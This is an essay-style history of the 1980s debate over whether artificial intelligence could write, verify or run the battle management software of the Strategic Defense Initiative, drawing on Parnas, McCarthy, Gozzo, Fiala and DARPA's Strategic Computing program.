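# Whether artificial intelligence could write or run the battle management software of the Strategic Defense Initiative

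## The software SDI needed and the jobs proposed for AI

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars", was a United States research program on defense against ballistic missiles, the rockets that carry nuclear warheads between continents. President Ronald Reagan called for it in March 1983, when he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The SDI Organization (SDIO), an office under the Secretary of Defense, ran the program. In the summer of 1985, the SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years, according to the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985).

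The SDI plans called for sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit, linked by computers. An attack might last only half an hour, so people could not direct the defense shot by shot, and battle management software would have to do it. This software became one of the most disputed parts of SDI. Some supporters hoped that artificial intelligence (AI) would make it possible by making decisions in battle, writing the code or helping to prove the code correct. Critics answered that software that relied on AI would deserve no more trust than any other, and perhaps less.

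Much of the argument goes back to David Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, had worked for more than eight years on real-time software (software that must respond by a deadline) for military aircraft, including the Navy's A-7. He did not object to weapons research as such. He sat on SDIO's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management until 28 June 1985, when he resigned and submitted eight short essays arguing that the software would not be trustworthy.

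How well the software had to perform depended on what the defense was for, and the two sides sometimes assumed different purposes. Parnas started from the President's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which he thought required software in which people could have extremely high confidence. By 1988 SDIO had a more gradual plan, which the Office of Technology Assessment described for Congress in *SDI* (1988). A first deployment would make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out, a second would keep them from destroying many strategic targets, and a third would eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who defended SDI, had already written in his draft notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that a deterrent effect does not require perfection. His point is fair for the first deployment, since an attacker who expects to lose an unknown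 share of his warheads may hold back, but it applies much less to the third, because one warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

### A missile's flight and the software's tasks

According to Borning (1987), a missile from the Soviet Union takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its flight has three main phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, the engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere. A carrier stage, called the post-boost vehicle, then releases the warheads, and the midcourse phase begins. This long stretch through space gives the defender the most time, but it is also where warheads are hardest to tell from decoys, because there is no air to slow the lighter decoys. In the terminal phase, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and the air slows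 the decoys more than the warheads, so the defender can tell them apart with a few minutes left to act.

Attacking missiles in the boost phase is attractive to a defender because a missile destroyed early never releases its warheads and decoys. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes an attack of thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. According to Borning, the ground radars of the 1980s picked up a missile only about halfway through its flight, so a boost-phase defense would have to work from satellites and act quickly. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official in charge of command and communications, put the limit at two to three minutes after launch in a speech that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Fast Track For C3I* (1984). Within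 that time, the defense also had to confirm that the launch was not a friendly one. Latham expected the defense to be "almost automatic".

According to Parnas, the software would have to warn of an attack quickly and reliably, and work out where the attack came from and what its likely targets were. It would have to calculate each missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys, and coordinate interception through all three phases of flight, including assigning sensors and weapons to targets. It would also have to control each weapon in detail and judge after each shot whether the target was destroyed. The tasks depend on one another, so the software would waste an interceptor if it mistook a decoy for a warhead, and would let a live warhead through if it mistook a miss for a hit.

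Latham's sketch divided this work among four "battle managers". Three would each handle one phase and pass their picture of the battle to the next. The fourth, above them, would collect the results, set the overall strategy and reconfigure the system as parts of it failed.

### Why this software was harder than other military software

Parnas names six features that made the job difficult. The programmers would have to write in assumptions about targets and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. The software would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons while the enemy attacked that network, so nobody could predict which parts would still be working. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions; as Latham asked, "how do we conduct a many-on-many test?" The battle would be over before a programmer could find and repair a fault. The calculations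 had absolute deadlines, but the amount of calculation depended on the attack, so the designers could not plan for a worst case. The software would also be larger than any before it, because it had to connect many sensors and weapons, each with its own complex software that its makers would keep changing. The Fletcher panel, a Pentagon study group that reported in February 1984, expected the software to contain 6 to 10 million instructions, according to a letter by McCarthy (1985).

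Other military programs share some of these features. A fighter's software also has hard deadlines and is used in battle. But the Navy follows even a minor change to such software with extensive ground tests and then flight tests in near-combat conditions, and faults still turn up in battle. Programmers then fix them. Parnas mentions helicopters that carried programmers to ships, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. SDI's software would have had neither such tests nor such repairs. He makes a similar point about programs that keep working when parts of the system fail. He had seen these succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during an enemy attack.

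The estimate of size deserves less weight than either side gave it. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, cites the same volume of the Fletcher study for an estimate of at least 10 million lines, and Adams reports later estimates above 40 million. The Heritage Foundation, by contrast, argued in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* that a decentralized design would break the software into smaller and simpler problems. McCarthy's draft notes call the 10 million figure "as good or bad as any other", because nobody had yet settled which devices would detect, sort and destroy the missiles. He meant this as a reason to discount the critics, but it also supports them, because nobody could specify what the software had to do without knowing what the hardware would be.

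### Correct, reliable, trustworthy, opaque

People on both sides said that the software would or would not "work", and the word covers several different claims.

A program is *correct* if it meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, shows that a correct program can still be useless to the person who wanted it. Suppose someone wants a program that factors numbers and writes this specification: given a number C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one fits, then proves that it meets the specification. The user enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. It will always return 1 and the number itself, and the proof is sound because the specification does not exclude 1. The user adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next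 version returns −1 and −14, which also meets the specification.

Smith concludes that such a proof shows only that two descriptions agree with each other, and he prefers to call the result "relative consistency". The specification for a defense system can also omit something important. On 5 October 1960 the American warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large force of Soviet missiles because its radar had detected the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their specification would probably have omitted it, and a proof against that specification would not have prevented the false alarm. People who knew that Khrushchev was in New York and that tensions were low prevented a disaster by conferring hurriedly, but a boost-phase defense would leave no time for such a conference.

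*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes correctness, which is the goal of verification, from reliability, which is the probability that a system will perform as it should. That probability depends on the conditions of use. For example, the designers of the Patriot missile system assumed that it would run for a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army sent it to Saudi Arabia and Israel, where it ran for days, and its clock built up an error that had never appeared while crews restarted the computer every few hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this error caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud missile on 25 February, and the Scud killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran.

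A program can also be reliable enough to use without being correct. Parnas thought most military software in daily use was probably incorrect. Managers release a program once testers find new errors at a low enough rate, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain.

Software is *trustworthy* if people have good evidence, before they need it, that it will do what they need. Parnas's case centered on trustworthiness. He told Mohr that even if SDIO managed to build the system, "we wouldn't trust" it, which he thought was the worst part. SDI's software might have performed perfectly in its one battle and still have been untrustworthy the day before. In his letter, McCarthy disputes a slightly different claim, that the programs are "impossible to make reliable". To answer Parnas, a defender of SDI has to say what evidence would be available before the first attack. McCarthy offers two kinds,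 computer-checked proofs about parts of the program and simulated battles harsher than a real one, so the dispute is about how strong such evidence would be.

An *opaque* program is one whose behavior people cannot predict or explain from its text or structure. Parnas used the phrase "poorly understood and hard to predict" to describe programs that AI researchers built up from human rules of thumb. An opaque program may run well for years, but people have to learn how it behaves mainly by watching it run, and SDI's software could not be run under realistic conditions. Opacity is therefore a more serious problem in missile defense than in an office, where people can report a wrong answer and correct it.

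### Three jobs for AI

Both sides agreed that the usual ways of writing software would not be enough. Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official to whom Parnas addressed his resignation, told Mohr that this was "probably true" and said SDIO had asked Parnas and the other panel members to look for new methods. AI was proposed as a source of such methods. The term covered three different jobs, and Parnas wrote a separate essay on each.

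The first job for AI is to make decisions in battle as part of the operational software. It might judge which objects are warheads or which weapon should fire at which target, and an error would do its damage during the attack. In 1985 the main candidate for this job was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules collected from human experts. Today it would more likely be a learned model, whose behavior comes from parameters fitted to data.

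In the second job, AI writes the code. Researchers in the 1980s called this automatic programming, in which a person states what is wanted and a computer produces the program. Its present form is the coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little human help. The AI in this job is support software that does its work years before any battle. The code it writes goes into service in its place, and may be ordinary code that people can read and test.

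The third job is to check the code, whoever wrote it. Program verification does this by mathematical proof, which need not involve AI, although a computer may search for the proof. Like the second job, checking is done before the battle, when people can still correct any errors they find.

Success at one of these jobs is little evidence of success at the others. If a program sorted warheads from decoys very well in trials, that result would apply to the decoys and sensors used in those trials. It would give no reason to think that a computer could write the millions of lines of code around the sorting program. If a computer could turn every specification into faultless code, someone would still have to specify how a decoy differs from a warhead, and Parnas doubted that any human expert could reliably tell them apart in flight. Similarly, a proof that the software never assigns two weapons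 to one target would not show that the targets are warheads rather than decoy balloons.

The second and third jobs support each other in one way. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof that code meets its specification, how the code was written matters much less, even if an opaque machine wrote it. But the proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so the factoring program that returns 1 and 14 would also pass. Parnas wrote that nobody had the information to write a specification for SDI that people could trust.

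## What SDI's supporters expected from AI

Commander Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, had conceded that current programming methods would probably not be good enough, but he was confident about testing. He told Mohr in July 1985 that computers could simulate possible attacks and so give SDIO a "realistic testing program". Such tests would cover only attacks that the simulation's designers had thought of.

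Others in and around the Pentagon expected more from AI. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) lists missile defense among seven promising uses of AI and advanced computers. A task force of Pentagon advisers under Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, wrote the report. Its members disagreed about how soon such uses would be practical, so the report includes many of their views as signed appendices, each with a warning that other members might not share them. Gozzo's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports what people working on SDI hoped AI would do.

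### Decisions in battle

Gozzo, an Air Force captain, held about forty interviews at the SDI office in the Pentagon, the Rome Air Development Center in New York, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and other defense organizations. The interviewees most often named four techniques: expert systems, knowledge-based systems (a near synonym), automatic programming, and natural language processing, which lets computers handle ordinary English. Most thought SDI would inevitably use AI because the defense would have to react very quickly. They expected expert systems to filter the sensor data, sort missiles from decoys and debris, and assign sensors to objects and weapons to targets. In a crisis, a person would keep only the power to override the system. One interviewee wanted to "keep him in the loop but out of the way". Another expected SDI to officially say that people were in the loop when in practice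 they would not be.

The interviewees' confidence is weak evidence that any of this would work. Only one had a degree in AI, and almost all had worked with AI for less than three years. Gozzo limited her interviews to defense organizations because she thought their staff would be more willing to talk, and every organization she contacted was already working on SDI. She had hoped to rank uses of AI by criteria such as cost and risk, but found the uses too immature to rate. She warned readers to treat her results as opinions, not facts.

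Some interviewees doubted that anyone could test an expert system. Its rules can combine in too many ways for testers to try them all, but the software left "no room for error". One person thought the only real test was to "fly it". Gozzo suggested that AI programs inside the system could test it periodically, or that knowledge-based simulators could imitate a battle. Testers would then also need evidence that these programs worked correctly.

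Gozzo claimed speed as AI's main advantage, concluding that AI techniques are "more efficient and faster than any other computer programs". William Perry, who later became Secretary of Defense, and Duane Adams took the opposite view in the Defense Science Board appendix on missile defense. They expected programmers to understand tasks such as tracking targets and judging hits well enough to write ordinary algorithms for them, which they thought would be more efficient than AI. They wrote that a missile defense system "does not appear to need" AI to perform its mission.

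Their view fits tasks such as tracking, where a program can follow a known series of calculations without searching through rules. One of Gozzo's interviewees estimated that keeping up with the data from one small sector would take two to five Symbolics machines, the fastest computers then available for AI programs, running eight hours a day. But AI might save time where an exact calculation takes too long. Perry and his co-author gave the example of assigning weapons to targets, where a computer might be unable to find the best assignment in time, but rules of thumb might do just as well with much less computation.

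They suggested four other jobs for AI:

- It might help commanders follow a growing crisis and look for ways to avoid a nuclear exchange.
- It might apply the rules of engagement, which govern when the defense may fire and which would change over the years.
- It might analyze images of a missile's carrier stage as it released its load, to tell warheads from decoys.
- It might diagnose and repair faults on satellites that had to run unattended for up to ten years.

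The satellite work is the easiest of these to defend, because much of it would take place in peacetime and engineers could learn from mistakes. Telling warheads from decoys is much harder. Gozzo noted that a program would depend heavily on prior information to sort objects, and that a war might bring objects nobody had seen before.

An expert system also needs experts. John Cushman, a retired Army general, wrote in another Defense Science Board appendix that modern warfare on land, at sea and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had experience of it. He proposed realistic simulations to make officers into experts, so that engineers could turn their knowledge into rules. Missile defense, which he was not writing about, had the same problem. Officers who trained against simulated missiles would become experts on the simulated enemy, whose decoys might differ from the real enemy's.

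The task force also described how far expert systems were from handling real operations. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and 10,000 items of data, and take a day to respond. A system that lives depended on would need 10,000 rules, 10 million items of data and a response within a second. The task force thought computers might become 10,000 times faster, but that would only cut the response time from a day to about nine seconds, even with the laboratory's small set of rules and data.

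The task force also warned that collecting the rules might cost more than all the hardware and other software. Until recently, each rule had cost about $1,000 to build. At that price, 10,000 rules would cost $10 million, a small fraction of the $33 billion that SDIO hoped to spend. The warning makes sense only if rules for real operations are much harder to obtain than those of earlier systems. They might be, since the task force said the work required "a full rational understanding" of the human behavior that the system was to copy.

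### Writing and maintaining the software

Perry and his co-author saw a greater need for automation in producing the software. A missile defense would contain hundreds of computers, and they called the software connecting them "the China Wall of the software world". They warned that it could take as long to build as the Great Wall if programmers used existing tools. They wanted automated tools that would make programmers much more productive, including knowledge-based tools for generating tests and modifying programs.

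Gozzo's interviewees had similar expectations. One predicted that the battle management software would need so much code that an expert system would have to help write it. Another thought that testing a single process would take 10,000 lines of code, and that the system might contain thousands of processes. At that rate, the tests for a thousand processes would take 10 million lines, about as many as Gozzo's sources expected for the battle management software itself. She therefore hoped that automatic programming would produce test code as well as the programs being tested.

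The Defense Science Board task force suggested that creating and maintaining software might be the most important use of expert systems, since every other use of computers depends on sound software. The Air Force was already planning a knowledge-based assistant for programmers. The task force also proposed expert systems to check code already in service. Programmers write in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, which the machine runs. If someone later changes the object code by hand, through error or malice, a supervisor may find the change very hard to detect. The proposed systems would translate object code back into a readable language and flag any block they could not interpret for people to examine.

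Interpreting blocks with an expert system is much less demanding than making decisions in battle, because an engineer can still examine any block the system fails to interpret. The case for tools that write code is weaker, because they could make programmers more productive without making the software more trustworthy. Programmers could also produce wrong code faster, and someone would have more code to check.

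### Fiala's estimate

In a paper from about 1988, Harvey Fiala, a software engineer at the aerospace company Rockwell International, estimated how much of SDI's software could be based on AI. He assumed an early system with 8 million lines of code and estimated the AI share separately for operational and support software.

| Software | Total lines | Share based on AI | Lines based on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
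| Operational | 3.0 million | 10% | 0.30 million |
| Support | 5.0 million | 45% | 2.25 million |
| Total | 8.0 million | 32% | 2.55 million |

Support software accounts for 2.25 million of the 2.55 million lines of AI code, or 88%. Most of the AI would therefore be used outside the battle, for jobs such as generating and verifying code, maintaining programs and training staff. Some of the other 12% would also run outside the battle, because Fiala counted critical software used before and after the fighting as operational. If the operational software contained no AI at all, the total would fall only from 32% to 28%, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to whether AI could run a battle.

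Fiala based the two percentages on the "general capabilities" of knowledge-based systems and did not show how he arrived at them. His main evidence was a survey of more than thirty expert systems for space work, ranging from early trials to systems in regular use, though he acknowledged that he generally did not know their current status. Rockwell's own EXCABL, which designed the cabling for the space shuttle's payload bay, cut the work on each design from six person-days to less than one person-hour. STALEX, which planned shuttle missions that carried communications satellites, reduced planning time by 70% compared with earlier computer tools. Both systems saved time on design and planning done on the ground, where engineers have time to check a result before anyone relies on it. These results are better evidence for his 45% for support software than for his 10% for operational software.

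Fiala also replied to Parnas. He thought several of Parnas's reasons were wrong but did not say which, and referred readers to a paper he had given at a Rockwell symposium. He added that there had been almost three years of progress since Parnas wrote, and that the first system would be much simpler than the full one, so the software could mature in phases.

The appeal to progress does not answer Parnas's objection, because faster computers and better programming tools would not provide a realistic test or a specification that people could trust. The lack of these did not result from the state of programming in 1985. The argument for starting with a simpler system is stronger, since a smaller program is easier to write and check, and a first deployment could deter an attack without being perfect. However, peacetime service would not expose the early system to a real attack, so its designers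 would still have little evidence of how it would perform in one when they built the larger version.

Fiala's employer, Rockwell, had a direct interest in the program. It held Air Force contracts to build a prototype of the Space Based Interceptor, which Fiala described as SDI's major defensive weapon, and to define its software. Fiala also warned that cancelling SDI would be "a serious blow to AI technology", and wrote that the program could give AI the boost it needed to become mature and accepted. The implication that AI was not yet mature is hard to reconcile with his claim that it was already advanced enough for 32% of SDI's software.

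According to Mohr, Parnas told Offutt that many researchers regarded SDI as a "pot of gold". A financial interest is a reason to want the calculation behind an estimate, though it does not make the estimate wrong. Fiala's paper does not provide a calculation.

### A simpler design

The Eastport Study Group, the panel from which Parnas resigned, was more optimistic than he was and looked for a solution in the design of the defense. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group concluded that the technology of the next several years could produce the battle management software. But it also called battle management, together with command and communications, the "paramount strategic defense problem", and wrote that software technology was developing against "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability.

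Those limits led the Eastport group to change what the software had to do. The group started from volume V of the Fletcher study, on battle management, which warned against designing the weapons and sensors first and writing software to control them afterwards. Drawing on that warning, the group wanted engineers to design the defense and its software together. It also favored designs that needed less coordination among their parts than the Fletcher study had implied.

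In such a design, each set of weapons and sensors would fight more independently, so the software would exchange fewer messages and make fewer joint decisions. If some parts failed, the rest could carry on. The group also expected testing to be easier, because engineers could study a small part of the defense and infer how the full deployment would perform.

The group preferred this to relying on "radical software development approaches". Its executive summary does not name AI, but the phrase seems to fit a plan in which computers would write millions of lines of code. Gozzo's interviewees were less settled on design. Most favored a distributed system, but none could say with certainty which arrangement was best.

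Unlike automatic programming, the Eastport proposal did not depend on an unproven way of writing code. Its promise about testing was less secure, because engineers can infer the performance of the whole from a part only if the parts fail independently, which Parnas did not expect under attack. If all the battle stations ran the same program, a decoy that fooled one could fool the others. A looser design also does not make any single station better at telling warheads from decoys, the task for which Gozzo's interviewees hoped to use expert systems.

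## Expert systems as decision-makers in battle

An expert system of the kind SDI's supporters wanted for battle has two main parts. The knowledge base contains facts and if-then rules, and the inference engine is a program that applies the rules to the facts.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led the team that built DENDRAL, which many regard as the first expert system. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the team interviewed scientists who could identify a molecule from its spectrum, and turned their reasoning into rules. When Feigenbaum and his colleagues announced the results in 1968, he emphasized his "knowledge principle", that an expert system's success depends mainly on the amount and quality of the knowledge in it. To build an expert system for SDI, someone would have had to supply knowledge about a kind of attack that had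 never happened.

### How an expert system reaches a decision

The following example is invented. Suppose the knowledge base contains four rules:

1. If an object cools fast, it is a decoy.
2. If an object spins steadily, it is a warhead.
3. If an object is a decoy, do not fire at it.
4. If an object is a warhead, assign the nearest free weapon to it.

The first rule makes sense because a light balloon holds little heat, and the second because an attacker may spin a warhead to keep it steady, while debris tumbles. If the attacker hides a warhead inside a balloon and fixes the two together, the infrared sensor measures only the balloon's skin, which cools fast, while the radar detects a steady spin.

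The sensors' software enters these two observations in the knowledge base as facts about the object. The inference engine then compares the facts with the "if" part of every rule, which is called matching. Rules 1 and 2 both match but give opposite answers, so the engine has to choose between them. Its designers might have programmed it to take the first matching rule on the list, the rule with the most conditions, or the rule in which the experts had most confidence. If it takes the first on the list, it concludes that the object is a decoy and records this as a new fact. When the engine repeats the matching, Rule 3 applies, so the defense holds its fire and the warhead gets through.

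An engineer who discovers this failure in a simulation can add a rule that any object that cools fast and spins steadily is a warhead, and tell the engine to prefer rules with more conditions. The system now fires at the hidden warhead, but it also fires at every empty balloon that spins steadily, which it had correctly ignored before. An attacker who guessed the rule could spin hundreds of empty balloons and use up the defense's weapons. To fix that, the engineer would need a feature that distinguishes a loaded balloon from an empty one, and there may not be one that the sensors can detect.

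The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature the system uses to describe an object, so 20 features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The engineer wrote the repair rule with one combination in mind, but the rule specifies only two of the features, so it applies to a quarter of the combinations, or 262,144.

A computer could run a million cases through the rules fairly quickly, but knowing the right answer in each case is harder. An expert who spent one minute on each combination would need about 17,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Even this estimate is too low, because real sensors produce measurements that change over time, and the right decision about one object may depend on the objects around it.

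### AI-1 and AI-2

Parnas's essay on AI distinguishes two meanings of the term. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a technique in which programmers study human experts, extract their rules of thumb and write a program that applies those rules. Expert systems are built this way, so they are AI-2 whatever problem they solve.

A program can belong to one category without belonging to the other. A program that recognizes speech by probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2, because it solves a problem that used to need a person without copying how people say they do it. A program that applies rules of thumb to a problem with a known exact solution is AI-2 but not AI-1. Parnas adds that the meaning of AI-1 keeps shifting. People in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic required intelligence, but people now regard it as mechanical.

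He had seen outstanding work in AI-1 but found no technique in it that was unique to AI. The researchers studied the physical and logical constraints of each problem and wrote a program to suit it. Their success with one problem therefore gave little reason to expect success with missile defense.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, reached a similar view independently of the dispute over SDI. Roland and Shiman quote his 1987 essay on the limits of AI, in which he argued that expert systems blurred the distinction between general principles of intelligence and "clever specialized programming". Schwartz did not oppose military computing, and later that year he took charge of the Pentagon office that funded much of America's AI research.

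The example of DENDRAL supports both men's arguments. Before Feigenbaum's team added any rules of thumb, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and his colleagues already had an algorithm that could list every possible molecule for a given chemical formula. The rules only had to guide the search through that list. Nobody had a comparable list of the decoys that the Soviet Union might build.

### Parnas's case against rules

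Parnas called the AI-2 approach "dangerous". He argued that the rules people give are faulty, that the way programmers combine them produces unpredictable programs, and that for some of SDI's tasks there are no experts to ask.

He wrote that the rules obtained by studying people turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". The two rules about cooling and spin show how this can happen even when each rule is sensible. An expert who says that decoys cool fast is thinking of ordinary decoys and does not mention the exceptions. Inconsistency is the easiest of these faults to deal with, since a computer can search the knowledge base for rules that match the same object and conflict, but it cannot search for a rule that nobody thought of.

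Gathering the rules was also slow. According to Roland and Shiman, MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system built in the 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, a system with 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. Programming became faster in the 1980s, when companies began to sell "shells", expert systems with a working inference engine and an empty knowledge base. But engineers still had to collect the knowledge for each new field. The slow pace does not prove that the rules were wrong, and medical rules could at least be tested on patients.

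Parnas described programmers as combining rules by trial and error, adding a new rule whenever they find a case that the old ones do not handle, and he found such programs hard to predict for this reason. The repair rule supports him, because its author could not see its effect by reading it alone. So does a later admission from Frederick Hayes-Roth, who helped found Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems. Roland and Shiman report that Hayes-Roth wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organize knowledge so that rule-based systems could be "scaled up without loss of intelligibility of performance".

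One advantage of expert systems is that they are less opaque than many other programs. Each rule is close to ordinary English, and a system can list the rules it used to reach a conclusion. An engineer who asks why it ignored the hidden warhead can see that the rule about cooling was responsible. This is very useful in an office or a hospital, where someone can read the explanation and overrule the conclusion. In a missile attack, the explanation would probably come too late. To trust the system before an attack, people must be able to predict what it will do with objects it has not yet encountered, and a list of the rules it used last time gives only limited help with that.

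The premise about missing experts is the most specific to SDI. Expert systems researchers worked on problems that people could already solve, but Parnas doubted that anyone could solve the problem posed by warheads and decoys in flight.

This is a very strong objection to expert systems, but it does not rule out other methods in the same way. No human expert can work out a missile's path by looking at it, yet a program can calculate the path from the laws of motion. A program might similarly calculate how fast a balloon of a certain size and weight should cool. A machine-learning model would not need an expert's rules either, because it learns from examples.

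However, both alternatives need information that the enemy controls. The calculation needs the balloon's weight and material, and the learned model needs examples of the decoys it will face. The lack of experts is a problem for rules in particular, but it results from a lack of knowledge that would hamper any method of telling decoys from warheads. Although Parnas's premise is about the experts, his wider case depends more on this missing knowledge.

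### The program that configured VAX computers

Supporters of expert systems could point to successes, but Parnas replied that every discussion cited the same one, a program that configured the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version of this program, R1 (later called XCON), in 1980. It helped Digital assemble machines to match each customer's order, and by the middle of the decade, according to Roland and Shiman, the company estimated that the program was saving it $40 million a year.

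Parnas thought the problem was probably not very difficult and that an ordinary algorithm might solve it, since the parts of a VAX were well designed and well understood. He had also read a paper reporting that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare", badly structured and hard to change. He believed good software engineering could produce a better program.

The savings show that XCON was useful, which Parnas did not deny. But Digital's estimate does not compare XCON with a well-written conventional program, so it cannot establish that rules were the best way to do the job. Parnas did not write such a program, so his claim that it would be better is an expert's untested judgment.

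He exaggerated when he said there was only one example. PROSPECTOR, which contained the knowledge of nine geologists, was also famous. CBS News reported in 1983 that it had helped a company discover molybdenum deposits at Mount Tolman in Washington State. But *Mind Games*, a *Processed World* article about the AI business, cites a correction by *Fortune* magazine that people had made the initial discovery and PROSPECTOR later found more ore. The article counts PROSPECTOR among "six or so" systems that enthusiasts always cited. PROSPECTOR's record fits another of Parnas's complaints. When he looked closely at claims for AI-2, he found that the program handled a few obvious cases and the author left the rest to future researchers. PROSPECTOR is a milder case, since it did find ore.

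Even if XCON worked perfectly, it would be weak evidence that an expert system could make decisions in a missile defense battle. Digital designed the parts of a VAX and could look up how they fitted together. If XCON left out a cable, someone would notice when assembling or installing the machine, and an engineer could correct the rules. In a missile attack, the enemy designs the objects the software must identify, tries to disguise them and may change them without warning. The people maintaining the rules would have no regular supply of corrected cases to learn from.

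### Expert systems for pilots and naval commanders

The best test of expert systems in military command came from Strategic Computing, a program separate from the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, started the program in 1983 to create what it called "machine intelligence". The agency had spent about $1 billion by the time the program ended in 1993.

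Many critics suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for SDI. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this, although SDIO paid for some of Strategic Computing's work on computer design. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, opposed SDI. He transferred as many of the agency's missile defense projects to SDIO as he could, and later said that SDI's technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime". But planners in both programs had similar hopes for AI. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the program, mentions missile defense as an extreme case in which the military would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable.

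The plan had three main applications. One was a self-driving vehicle, which depended mostly on computer vision. The other two relied heavily on expert systems. The Pilot's Associate would help a fighter pilot with five cooperating expert systems, one each for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot. The battle management systems would help naval commanders follow events and choose a response.

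DARPA also wanted much larger and faster expert systems. According to Roland and Shiman, existing systems ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 per second. DARPA promised several expert systems working together, with 30,000 rules firing at 12,000 per second. It paid Teknowledge and another young company, IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose shells that other contractors could build on.

Neither company produced the general tool that DARPA wanted. Both found that they could make useful components but could not combine them into one system. Contractors who needed expert systems had to write much more specialized software. By 1987, Hayes-Roth gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more, and his 1992 revision of the same article made no prediction about speed. In 1993 he concluded that the existing technology had "no hope" of producing robust and general humanlike intelligence.

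A lack of money may have been part of the reason. Congress and DARPA's own leaders cut the Strategic Computing budget sharply in 1986, and some insiders blame the cuts for the program's failures. But the AI projects lost less than the others that year, falling from a planned $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and they received $22.9 million the next year. Schwartz made deeper cuts to expert systems after he took over in late 1987. He thought more money would not help without new ideas.

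A lack of computing power does not explain the result either. Strategic Computing's most visible success was in parallel computers, which use many processors at once. Roland and Shiman conclude that AI could not exploit the powerful machines the program produced. SDI's supporters hoped that faster hardware would take expert systems from the laboratory to the battlefield, but large general-purpose expert systems did not emerge even though the hardware improved greatly.

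The applications had mixed results:

| System | Intended job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the readiness of Pacific Fleet ships and help allocate them | In routine use by 1987; did in 90 minutes work that took the staff about 15 hours |
| Combat Action Team | Assess threats to a group of ships around an aircraft carrier and recommend responses | Went to sea on the USS *Carl Vinson* in 1986; the Navy found it useful, but it could not operate in real time |
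| Pilot's Associate | Help a fighter pilot to plan, assess threats and choose tactics | Produced some useful components before its cancellation |

FRESH was a success and showed that expert systems could be useful to the military. But it dealt mainly with the Navy's own ships, whose condition the Navy knew and had no reason to disguise. Experienced officers tested it alongside their normal work, with the same data that reached headquarters, and told the developers what to change. The staff also had time to check its answers. FRESH took 90 minutes to do what had taken 15 hours, but a missile launched from the Soviet Union when it started would have landed an hour before it finished.

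The Combat Action Team system was closer to what SDI needed because it had to recognize threats from an enemy, so its trouble with speed was more serious than it would have been for FRESH. Secrecy also made it harder to develop, as it would have for SDI. The Navy kept much of the system's knowledge secret, and the researchers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances. They had to guess what kind of information the system would contain and develop it with false data. The Navy removed everything classified before sending an upgraded version back to them, so they could not see how the system was using the real information. Knowledge of Soviet warheads and decoys would have been at least as secret. SDI could have hired people with clearances, but it would then have had fewer experts to choose from and fewer outsiders to find mistakes.

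### The critics and the radar

The plan for Strategic Computing opens its military case with a story from a recent war, in which one side had a computer-controlled radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and found a way to confuse it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and flew off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar followed the center of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home took several days to recreate the situation, write and test a solution, and have it flown to the front. DARPA argued that such cases called for intelligent computers that could adapt to behavior their designers had not anticipated.

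Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman disputed this in an assessment of the plan that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness*, and all three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against giving computers control over nuclear war. They argued that any computer system, however complex and with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. They also objected that the plan would extend automation from calculation to military decisions.

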